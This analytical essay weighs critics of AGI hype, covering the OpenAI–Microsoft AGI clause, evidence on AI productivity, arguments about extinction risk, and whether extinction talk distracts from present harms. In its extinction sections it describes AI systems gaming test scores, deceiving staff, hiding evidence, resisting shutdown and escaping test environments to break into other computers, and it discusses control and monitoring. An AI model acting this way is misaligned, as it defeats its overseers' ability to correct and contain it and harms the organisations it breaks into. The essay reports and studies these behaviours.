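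The promise of AGI is hard to disprove because both its meaning and its date are uncertain. If a new model disappoints users, the company can call it only a step towards AGI, and if a predicted date passes, it can name another. Vagueness also helps with fundraising, because investors who want different things can all back the same goal. Venture capitalists are especially receptive, since they expect most of their investments to fail and rely on an occasional enormous success. A small chance of owning part of the whole economy may appeal to them more than a good chance of owning a decent software firm.

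This is a better explanation of how a vague goal attracted so much money than the idea that investors wanted to become posthuman. The claim that nobody can check the promises is weaker, because Belsunces Gonçalves cites several forecasts with dates. In 2011 Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024 Amodei said it might come as early as 2026, or much later, and in 2025 Hassabis spoke of 2030. Amodei's "much later" does protect him from refutation, but Legg named a specific year and had not pushed it back by 2023.

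Belsunces Gonçalves's theory of deep hype also has the fault he finds in AGI. He counts both hopeful and frightening claims as hype, and treats both near and distant predicted dates as evidence for his view, so it is hard to think of anything an AI executive could say that he would not count. At one point he writes that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", although elsewhere he calls its feasibility controversial. If engineers did build an AGI, some of the claims he calls fictions would have been correct forecasts.

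### Two essays about the future

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks at how company leaders claim the authority to describe the future. He compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age", of about 1,000 words, and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", of about 10,000. His method is critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that asks how a text's wording and omissions serve the position of its writer. He finds four moves in both essays:

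- *Self-exemption.* The writer denies being a prophet and then prophesies.
- *Teleological naturalisation.* AGI appears as the next stage of history, not as something that particular companies have chosen to build.
- *Qualified acknowledgment.* The writer admits that there are serious risks, but fits them into a story that ends well.
- *Implicit indispensability.* The writer's company is central to the good future, though the essay never presents it as a business with something to sell.

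Altman writes that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". Barkett reads this as a moral warrant because it implies that whoever builds the technology acts for humanity and not for a firm. He also argues that rivals have good reason to sound different. Since Altman and Amodei make the same rhetorical moves anyway, he attributes these at least partly to their companies' position, while allowing that imitation and market pressure may have contributed.

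Two essays can't establish this without a comparison. A retired professor who expected AGI and owned no shares might make the first three moves too, as might a campaigner for a new vaccine. Barkett acknowledges that his method does not show whether readers were persuaded. He also sets aside whether the forecasts are accurate, so his analysis doesn't rule out that Amodei's essay is both self-serving and right.

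### An argument to end other arguments

The AI Now Institute focuses more on what politicians do with such promises. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal so abstract and absolute takes priority over everything else. Its main example is Schmidt's reasoning about the climate. People selling earlier technical fixes had to explain how their product would solve the problem, whereas believers in AGI can say that AGI will find the solution. The institute sees the same reasoning in proposals to dismantle the American government on the grounds that superintelligence will soon require a new one.

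If AGI would be worth $1,000 trillion, then even a 0.1% chance of it is worth $1 trillion, more than nearly any school or railway that could be built instead. The mistake is to credit that whole chance to whichever project is seeking funding. A town considering a data centre should count only how much that data centre raises the probability of AGI, which may be hardly at all.

Appeals to AGI probably do not end other arguments, since voters evidently still weigh the promised future against their electricity bills. When Horgan asked Bender in April 2026 what hope there was of slowing AI down, she pointed to the many communities and politicians who oppose new data centres. Republicans and Democrats have worked together to block them, largely over electricity prices and property values.

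Critics can spread hype themselves. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, named this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. It occurs when critics accept sellers' claims about what a product can do but call it terrible instead of wonderful. One of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which former employees of technology companies describe social media as an almost irresistible means of controlling behaviour. That description exaggerates its power in a way that would appeal to advertisers. Bender and Hanna apply similar reasoning to warnings of human extinction, which they regard as another form of advertising.

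Critics of AI hype can easily repeat it by mistake. In his sympathetic account of Bender's talk, Horgan suggests renaming data centres "Job-Annihilating Black Holes". The joke works only if AI can do those jobs, which is what AI companies tell employers.

Vinsel advises finding out whether a technology works before worrying about its effects. That is usually sensible, but people can still lose their jobs to a product that works badly if managers believe in it. Critics can warn about this harm without exaggerating what the product can do. Bender reports that translators lost work during the excitement over ChatGPT. Clients offered them lower-paid work correcting machine translations, though this was not correspondingly easier than translating from scratch.

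### The AGI clause

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows what happened when a great deal of money depended on the term "AGI".

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received commercial rights to its technology. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, unusually, these rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. This condition suited OpenAI, which had promised AGI to all of humanity and could hardly sell it to one company in advance. The condition was also good publicity because it implied that OpenAI expected to build something too important to sell. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that it defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter.

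Those words don't specify how to measure "most economically valuable work". In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, it would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

This financial definition of AGI is absurd as a definition of intelligence. It could include an accounting program with enough subscribers and would exclude a machine that could prove any theorem but had no customers. It makes more sense as a payment term, because it let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its backers what it owed them. Planning documents from early 2023 support this reading. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft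 was aiming for a $92 billion return on investments of about $13 billion.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter stayed the same, and public reports don't settle how it related to the contractual one. The common criticism that the $100 billion is what OpenAI really means by AGI therefore goes too far. In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition was unchanged, but didn't say what it was.

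OpenAI and Microsoft were probably bound to disagree about who would decide whether AGI had been reached. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early. In October 2025, when OpenAI was restructuring and wanted Microsoft's support, the two companies changed the terms. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032, even if AGI came sooner. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

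The panel lost its role after six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the revenue payments would continue until 2030, up to a maximum total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence until 2032 but lost its exclusive rights. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* attributes the negotiations to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," and mentioned relief from the fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause (also published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, 2026).

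Microsoft and OpenAI tried a description of AGI, a sum of money and a panel in their contract before they settled on calendar dates. At the end of October 2026, Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) still described the April terms as binding. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) concludes that AGI now matters between the two companies almost purely as a narrative.

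The episode strongly supports the objection that AGI has no usable definition, at least for lawyers. Its bearing on hype is less clear. Microsoft gave something up to be rid of the clause, but that doesn't show it took AGI seriously. OpenAI could have declared AGI without building it, so a Microsoft that distrusted its partner had reason to fear a declaration even if it didn't believe AGI would be built.

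### Whether the buyers are disappointed

If Bender and Hanna are right that AI is a con, its customers should eventually notice. The financial evidence from 2026 requires careful interpretation because much of the money moves between AI companies.

Microsoft received $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI between July and September, nearly 11% of its sales, according to Infobae. Most of this was presumably OpenAI's own spending on data centres, so the figure may overstate demand for AI. Microsoft did not separate its share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, from what OpenAI paid it for computing. If the whole sum were revenue share, OpenAI would have had sales of $50 billion in three months, which nobody has reported.

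Investors pay for some of that spending. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI also announced that it would partner with Amazon and get computing from Nvidia, so some of the money will probably return to the investors as sales. It isn't fraudulent for a supplier to finance a customer, but such sales don't show that OpenAI's own customers are satisfied.

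Paying users are better evidence. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that more than 9 million people paid to use ChatGPT for work. It also reported 1.6 million weekly users of Codex, its programming tool, more than triple the number at the start of the year. These are the company's own figures, and a manager may buy subscriptions only because competitors have. Still, programmers can usually tell whether a program runs, so it is unlikely that hype is fooling a growing number of them into using Codex.

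Customers can misjudge how much they gain, however. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported in early 2026 that AI now probably did save time. It could not estimate how much, partly because many programmers refused to take on tasks without AI. Their refusal suggests that they valued the tools, but the first trial showed that programmers can be wrong about how much time AI saves them.

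Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for effects of chatbots across the economy by linking surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had spread quickly in the 11 occupations they studied, but had barely changed earnings or hours by the end of 2024. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, which makes chatbots useful but falls far short of ending work. Because the data stop in 2024, they don't show what the models of 2026 can do.

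The accusation of a con fits some products, such as programs that supposedly detect criminality from a face, but it fits programming tools poorly, since they seem to have improved from a possible hindrance to a help in about a year. A company that sells a useful assistant can still make inflated promises that it will lead to AGI.

A financial crash would not settle the matter either. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, but the trains kept running. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% after the dot-com boom ended in 2000, but the company survived.

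### What would count against the thesis

Critics who call AGI hype should be able to say what would change their minds. Bender and Hanna's claim about products would be hard to defend if independent trials kept finding large gains in ordinary work, and if customers kept paying once prices covered the full cost of computing. The claim that AI companies need the promise of AGI to attract investors would be hard to defend if they dropped the promise and investors kept funding them.

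Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collects signs that executives are backing away from the term "AGI". Altman said in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term". Amodei says he has always disliked it, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, calls it outdated. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce described it as marketing "hypnosis". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone would soon achieve AGI as his company's contract defined it.

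Gizmodo's explanation is that the companies have realised language models can't reach AGI. That is possible, but executives may also have tired of a word that nobody can define, or found that they can sell programming tools without it. The large investments of February 2026 came after most of these remarks, which suggests that investors did not need to hear the word, though they may still have been investing in the idea. In April Altman was again writing about "truly general AI".

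Gizmodo also notes that OpenAI has begun to talk about building an AI that can do research on its own. This goal is easier to check than AGI, because other scientists can examine the system's research and find out how much of it people had to do. It fits the theory of deep hype badly, since a company that depended on vague goals would not choose one that is easier to check.

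## How the critics answer arguments about human extinction

Many people who fear AI worry most about an AI that can do research on its own, because it could research how to build a better AI. In November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity might lose control of systems that improve themselves this way. Two months earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), afterwards put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

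Landgrebe and Smith, Bender, Gebru and other critics of AGI reject such warnings, but they reject different steps of the argument.

### The argument

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument that AI poses one runs:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves at planning, programming, science and other activities that bring power.
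2. At least one of these systems will have goals that differ from what people want.
3. It could gain the means to act on those goals even if people resisted.
4. People might fail to notice or stop it in time.
5. So AI might cause human extinction, or leave people permanently without control of their future.

The argument for extinction risk doesn't depend on the system hating anyone. Training rewards whatever developers can measure, which may differ from what they want, so a system trained to score well on tests might learn to pursue the score by any method that works. Almost any goal also gives a system a reason to acquire money and computing power, and to stop people from switching it off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks how far an AI might go if it broke into another company's computers to get a good test score. It might deceive the company's staff, hide the evidence,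 or resist being shut down if that would spoil the score.

The conclusion is only that this *might* happen, so mild doubt about a premise doesn't refute it. Suppose somebody gives each of the four premises a 50% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true. Then the chance that all four are true is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If a critic persuades her to lower the first premise to 10%, the total falls to 1.25%, which is still alarming when everybody's life is at stake. To dismiss the argument, a critic has to show that at least one premise is almost certainly false.

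Some critics think the percentages that experts give for AI risk are invented. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, a list of their essays, call estimates of existential risk too unreliable to inform policy and describe them as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". The estimates also concern different events. Hubinger's covers extinction within a decade, whereas Dario Amodei's 25% is the chance that "things go really, really badly". But if nobody can estimate the probability, critics can't claim to know that it is tiny.

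The disagreement about human extinction is mostly over what will happen rather than what matters. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Pessimists and optimists seldom disputed current facts, and differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. The guests on one podcast are a narrow sample. Some critics also object to the way people frame the question.

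### Whether anyone can build such a system

Landgrebe and Smith deny the first premise. They argue that no machine can ever match human intelligence, so none will outwit humanity. But neither their argument nor the claimed proof about learning human behaviour establishes that such a machine is impossible, and a machine might be dangerous without matching people at everything.

Bengio made this reply in Delhi in February 2026, at the launch of the International AI Safety Report, when he said that uneven systems would be "dangerous in the wrong hands" (quoted by Das). The report describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. An agent like that could do a great deal of damage without being able to teach a class or manage an office, even if AGI were impossible or nobody could define it.

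But "in the wrong hands" describes misuse by people. Franzen also worries about people using AI to "oppress, hurt and kill" one another, more than about AI killing everybody. The extinction argument concerns a system that acts against everyone's wishes, including its owner's. Bengio's reply shows that a system could be dangerous without being AGI, but not that an uneven system could defeat all human resistance. A system with a serious weakness, such as being unable to remember what it learned last week, might be fairly easy to stop.

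### Whether a product can have goals

Bender and Gebru object to describing AI systems as agents with their own aims. They argued this most fully in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risks, had published an open letter, which Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Bengio and Musk.

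The letter cited the stochastic parrots paper, and the four women who wrote that paper were not pleased. In a reply that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March, they endorsed some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media. They dismissed the warnings about "powerful digital minds" as "fearmongering and AI hype" and blamed them on longtermism. Their reasoning was roughly this:

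1. Calling these systems minds exaggerates what they can do, and encourages people to trust their output.
2. It also "misattributes agency". The system appears to cause the harm, although people and companies decided to build it and put it to use.
3. Governments should therefore regulate the companies, by making them disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their products produce.
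4. The people whom AI affects most, such as artists whose work companies have taken and workers who filter violent output, should have a say in the rules.

They also complained that the letter ignored harms already under way. (Whether fear of extinction displaces concern about such harms is a separate question.)

These critics are right about responsibility, but this doesn't answer the argument about extinction. If a virus escaped from a laboratory, the laboratory would be to blame and the virus would have no intentions, but people would still catch it. Similarly, a company can be fully responsible for a system it can no longer control. The argument requires a system to have "goals" only in the loose sense that a chess program has the goal of winning. The program has no desires, but it keeps finding moves that lead to checkmate and changes its plan when an opponent blocks it.

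To refute the premise about goals, Bender and Gebru would have to show that AI systems can't persistently pursue an outcome in this loose sense. In 2023 they called the risks "hypothetical" and relied on their earlier account of language models as systems that string words together. That account is a better fit for a model that only writes text than for an agent that can run programs and react to the results.

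Bender met this reply two years later, when she and Hanna discussed *AI 2027* on their podcast. *AI 2027* is a forecast in story form, written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly surpass people. In a note, *AI 2027* invites readers who doubt that machines understand anything to substitute "behaves as if it understands". Bender and Hanna (2025), in *AGI*, reject the substitution. Bender says it makes a great difference whether people believe what they read or realise it is synthetic text. That is true when the output is an essay, but not when it is a command that another computer carries out.

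Hanna questioned the huge data centres in the story, since Microsoft and others seemed to be cutting back on construction. Spending has since increased. Anthropic alone has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. The two hosts mostly did not try to refute the forecast. Bender said of the forecasters, "we're gonna ridicule them", and the ridicule was entertaining but didn't identify a false premise.

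Margaret Mitchell's objection to the 2023 letter was more practical. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". A pause needs a threshold that inspectors can check, and the letter did not include one. She also thought the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Musk announced his own AI company less than four months after signing the letter.

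### Whether capability brings power

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor answer differently. They expect AI to keep improving and to change society about as much as electricity did, but they deny that a system which becomes very capable will soon become very powerful.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful technologies, and not as a separate species. The paper counts electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean trivial. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it divides the "slippery" concept of intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how much the system can change the world around it. The paper predicts that people and organisations will keep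 most of the power, and that more and more jobs will consist of directing and supervising AI.

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes four stages between a technical advance and its effect on society. Researchers improve a model, developers turn it into products, users learn to work with those products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. An AI that improved its own design would not remove such obstacles, because they lie outside the AI.

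This is good evidence against forecasts that AI will transform the economy within a year or two, but weaker evidence about a system that acts without permission. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to buy it, train staff and satisfy regulators, but an AI agent that breaks into the hospital's computers can skip those steps. The essay *ai is not normal technology* raises a related objection, that AI may have gradual effects at first and still prove unlike earlier technologies.

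Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that existential threats are a valid concern and that he is glad people study them.

Their case on safety depends on a separate distinction between alignment and control. Alignment means giving a system the right goals, while control means limiting what it can do whatever its goals are, for example by restricting its internet access and monitoring its actions. If control works, a misaligned system can't gain the means to do much harm. In September 2025 they wrote that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later, after AI agents had escaped from several companies' tests, they described control as "not a solved problem"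 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They still think known methods would have prevented the best-known escape, but they think people will keep control of more capable agents only by investing enough in new methods. That is a large change of position, and to their credit, they discuss how their views have changed in part of the essay.

LeCun is also confident that people can stop a dangerous system. Koçak and colleagues present his reasons alongside those of Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible in the long run. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects advances to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy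 answers that people would have no second chance after extinction.

Yampolskiy identifies a real gap in LeCun's history, because in every past case somebody survived to develop the countermeasure. But he overstates his case when he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. No known law of physics forbids such control, so the comparison fails for the same reason as Landgrebe and Smith's. He argues that safety would require software without a single bug for a century or more, although most bugs don't kill anyone.

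### Gebru's case in 2026

Gebru's more recent replies focus on the motives of the people who warn of extinction. On 29 September 2026, Trump and several technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, in the Democracy Now! interview where she discussed regulatory capture, Gebru called warnings of extinction overblown. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that she thought the executives wanted to police themselves so that courts could not hold their companies liable under existing laws.

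In November she told Duran that the companies were emphasising the danger more because OpenAI and Anthropic were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. Later she objected to treating AI mainly as a matter of national security. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* summarises her argument to CNN that this framing can remove decisions from public debate.

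Her explanation of the warnings fits too many outcomes. She also told Duran that the companies were now using the danger as "an excuse not to IPO" (hold an initial public offering of shares). If warnings are a sales pitch when a company sells shares and an excuse when it doesn't, neither decision can count against her explanation. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Anthropic went ahead with its offering two weeks later, on 19 November.

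According to Common Dreams, the company's draft prospectus listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of advanced AI and warned that Claude models might "resist shutdown". These warnings would be a strange way to attract buyers, but they don't prove that the company is sincere. A company selling shares has to disclose serious risks, and its lawyers have every reason to include any risk that might lead to a lawsuit.

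Gebru also recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Musk was therefore giving this warning years before OpenAI had anything to sell. The share offerings can't explain where the idea came from, though they may explain why executives talk about the danger more often.

Many people who warn of human extinction have little or nothing to gain from AI sales. Bengio is a university professor. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%, and has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Coxon resigned from his job and has pledged to donate his shares in Anthropic. Gebru and her co-authors partly answered this point in 2023 by writing that academics in AI largely depend on Silicon Valley's money. That may be true of many, but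 it hardly explains why someone would resign and pledge to donate his shares. Coxon's sacrifice is evidence only that he believes the warning, which could still be wrong.

Companies have also held back their own models over safety concerns. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause in the training of its most capable models, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. These decisions are better evidence of concern than speeches, but they don't show that OpenAI feared extinction, since a car maker that discovers bad brakes also stops production. The caution didn't delay new models for long either, as OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November.

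### Faulty products or early loss of control

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing got out of their restricted environments and broke into other organisations' computers. The best-known case involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor report that most cybersecurity specialists saw these as faulty products from careless companies and blamed a failure to adopt basic precautions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues. Gebru and Bender made a similar argument in 2023. This view has the advantage of directing attention to people who could have prevented the break-ins.

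On the other reading, the incidents were an early stage of losing control. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the largest case. She wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and feared that future agents would hide their tracks better. Her percentage is an impression, since there is no way to measure progress toward a takeover. Astral Codex Ten cites Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, and so would say that OpenAI's agents had only misbehaved.

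Both readings can be true of the same event, since a car with bad brakes is a faulty product and its driver has also lost control of it. But they predict different things. If the break-ins were ordinary faults, they should become rarer as companies adopt ordinary security. If they were early signs of something worse, more capable agents should keep getting past precautions that stopped earlier ones. A single year in which companies neglected the precautions isn't enough evidence to tell which prediction is right.

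### What each reading would have governments do

Narayanan and Kapoor propose several measures that people who fear extinction could also support. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, which is close to what Gebru and her co-authors demanded in 2023. They also want better methods of control, tools that put known methods into practice, and standards for how AI companies run themselves.

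The two readings differ over whether liability is enough. Liability works for faulty products because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and victims can collect if prevention fails. The Common Dreams article on public offerings argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, which would be impossible after an extinction. The article therefore calls for licensing, independent tests before release, and a public authority legally able to stop a dangerous project. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari goes further and wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. On the faulty-product reading, such a ban would forbid something nobody can build and do nothing about the products already on sale.

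Both readings also give a reason for rules to begin before a product is released. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, so governments could worry less about the speed of development. But the agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 were still in testing. Rules that apply only once a product reaches customers would have come too late for the victims, even if the agents were nothing more than faulty software.

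That leaves the question of who decides when to stop. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, point out that a company can recognise the danger and continue anyway because it expects its rivals to continue. The signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru and her co-authors quoted that line with approval and added that academics shouldn't make the decisions either.

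## Whether talk of extinction displaces present harms and serves the companies

Critics who complain that warnings of extinction ignore present harms, as Gebru and her co-authors did in 2023, often make two factual claims. They say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms and that it helps AI companies get the rules they want. Either claim could be true or false whether or not AI might kill everyone.

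### Harms that have already happened

The critics have four kinds of harm in mind, all of them well documented.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that software American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care discriminated against Black patients. The software predicted each patient's medical costs and treated these as a measure of illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from about 18% to 47%.

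*Badly paid data work.* The Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI are the best-known case.

*Energy use.* Musk's company xAI powered a data centre in Memphis with gas turbines for months before the county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. Residents of nearby, mostly Black neighbourhoods with a long history of industrial pollution had objected to the fumes.

*Concentrated power.* In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings about AI that senior members of the European Commission held were with the AI industry.

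### Whether people worry less about them

*Big bang, low bar* discusses a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some people in the industry agreed, including Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who warned that November against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. So the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction can also serve a company that would rather not have rules about catastrophes.

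Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction stories make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

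The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so about three would pass the usual statistical test by chance even if headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed significance. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which deserves more weight because it had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of a random selection.

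This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people forget about bias. But the participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, so the ratings don't show how such coverage would affect the way a foundation divides limited money between them.

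Some readers have claimed more than the result supports. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open any effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

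Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy groups, report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They say people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect an event as remote as extinction with their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, anyone who wants the public to demand regulation has a practical reason to talk about present harms.

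### Press coverage, money and laws

The press does neglect the critics, but fear of extinction may not be the reason. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, cite an analysis of 1,000 articles about AI in which no representative of civil society was among the 25 people or organisations that journalists quoted most. In another analysis, 67% of the *New York Times*'s quotations came from technology companies and 6% from civil society. Journalists who rely on companies this heavily would probably do so whether or not the story was about extinction. Public interest in the critics' subjects also held up, with Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rising after the wave of extinction stories in spring 2023.

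Grants also went up. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. These figures rule out a sudden loss of funding, but they don't show what the critics would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. Foundations may also have planned the 2023 grants before the wave of stories began.

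The best evidence on research itself comes from *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which reviews 383 papers on making AI safe, selected from nearly 2,800. The largest group dealt with errors caused by noisy or unusual data, and the next largest with the difficulty of monitoring what a system is doing. Only a few discussed human extinction directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the field is much broader than its reputation suggests.

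Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method partly explains this. They searched for papers containing forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", and machine learning researchers routinely use "robust" to describe a system that copes with messy data. They also drew mainly on peer-reviewed work published before November 2023, which excluded most of the writing from AI companies and online forums, where extinction is discussed most. They acknowledge these gaps. Research on noisy data also doesn't address wages in Nairobi, so even a very broad field of AI safety might do little about the harms that critics care about most.

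Policymakers have given the critics some grounds for complaint, but they have also addressed present harms. At the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about catastrophes, and the fourth covered subjects ranging from democracy to fairness. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers. Two days before the summit, Joe Biden signed an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophes. The US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, the subject of *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), included one on election deepfakes. Within about a month in 2024, California's governor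 vetoed the state's main bill about catastrophic risk and signed 17 other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes.

The European Union has weakened protection against present harms, though for a different reason. In July 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest. The industry had asked for "simplification", a request it could make without mentioning extinction, and Birhane and colleagues criticise the European Commission for taking it up uncritically.

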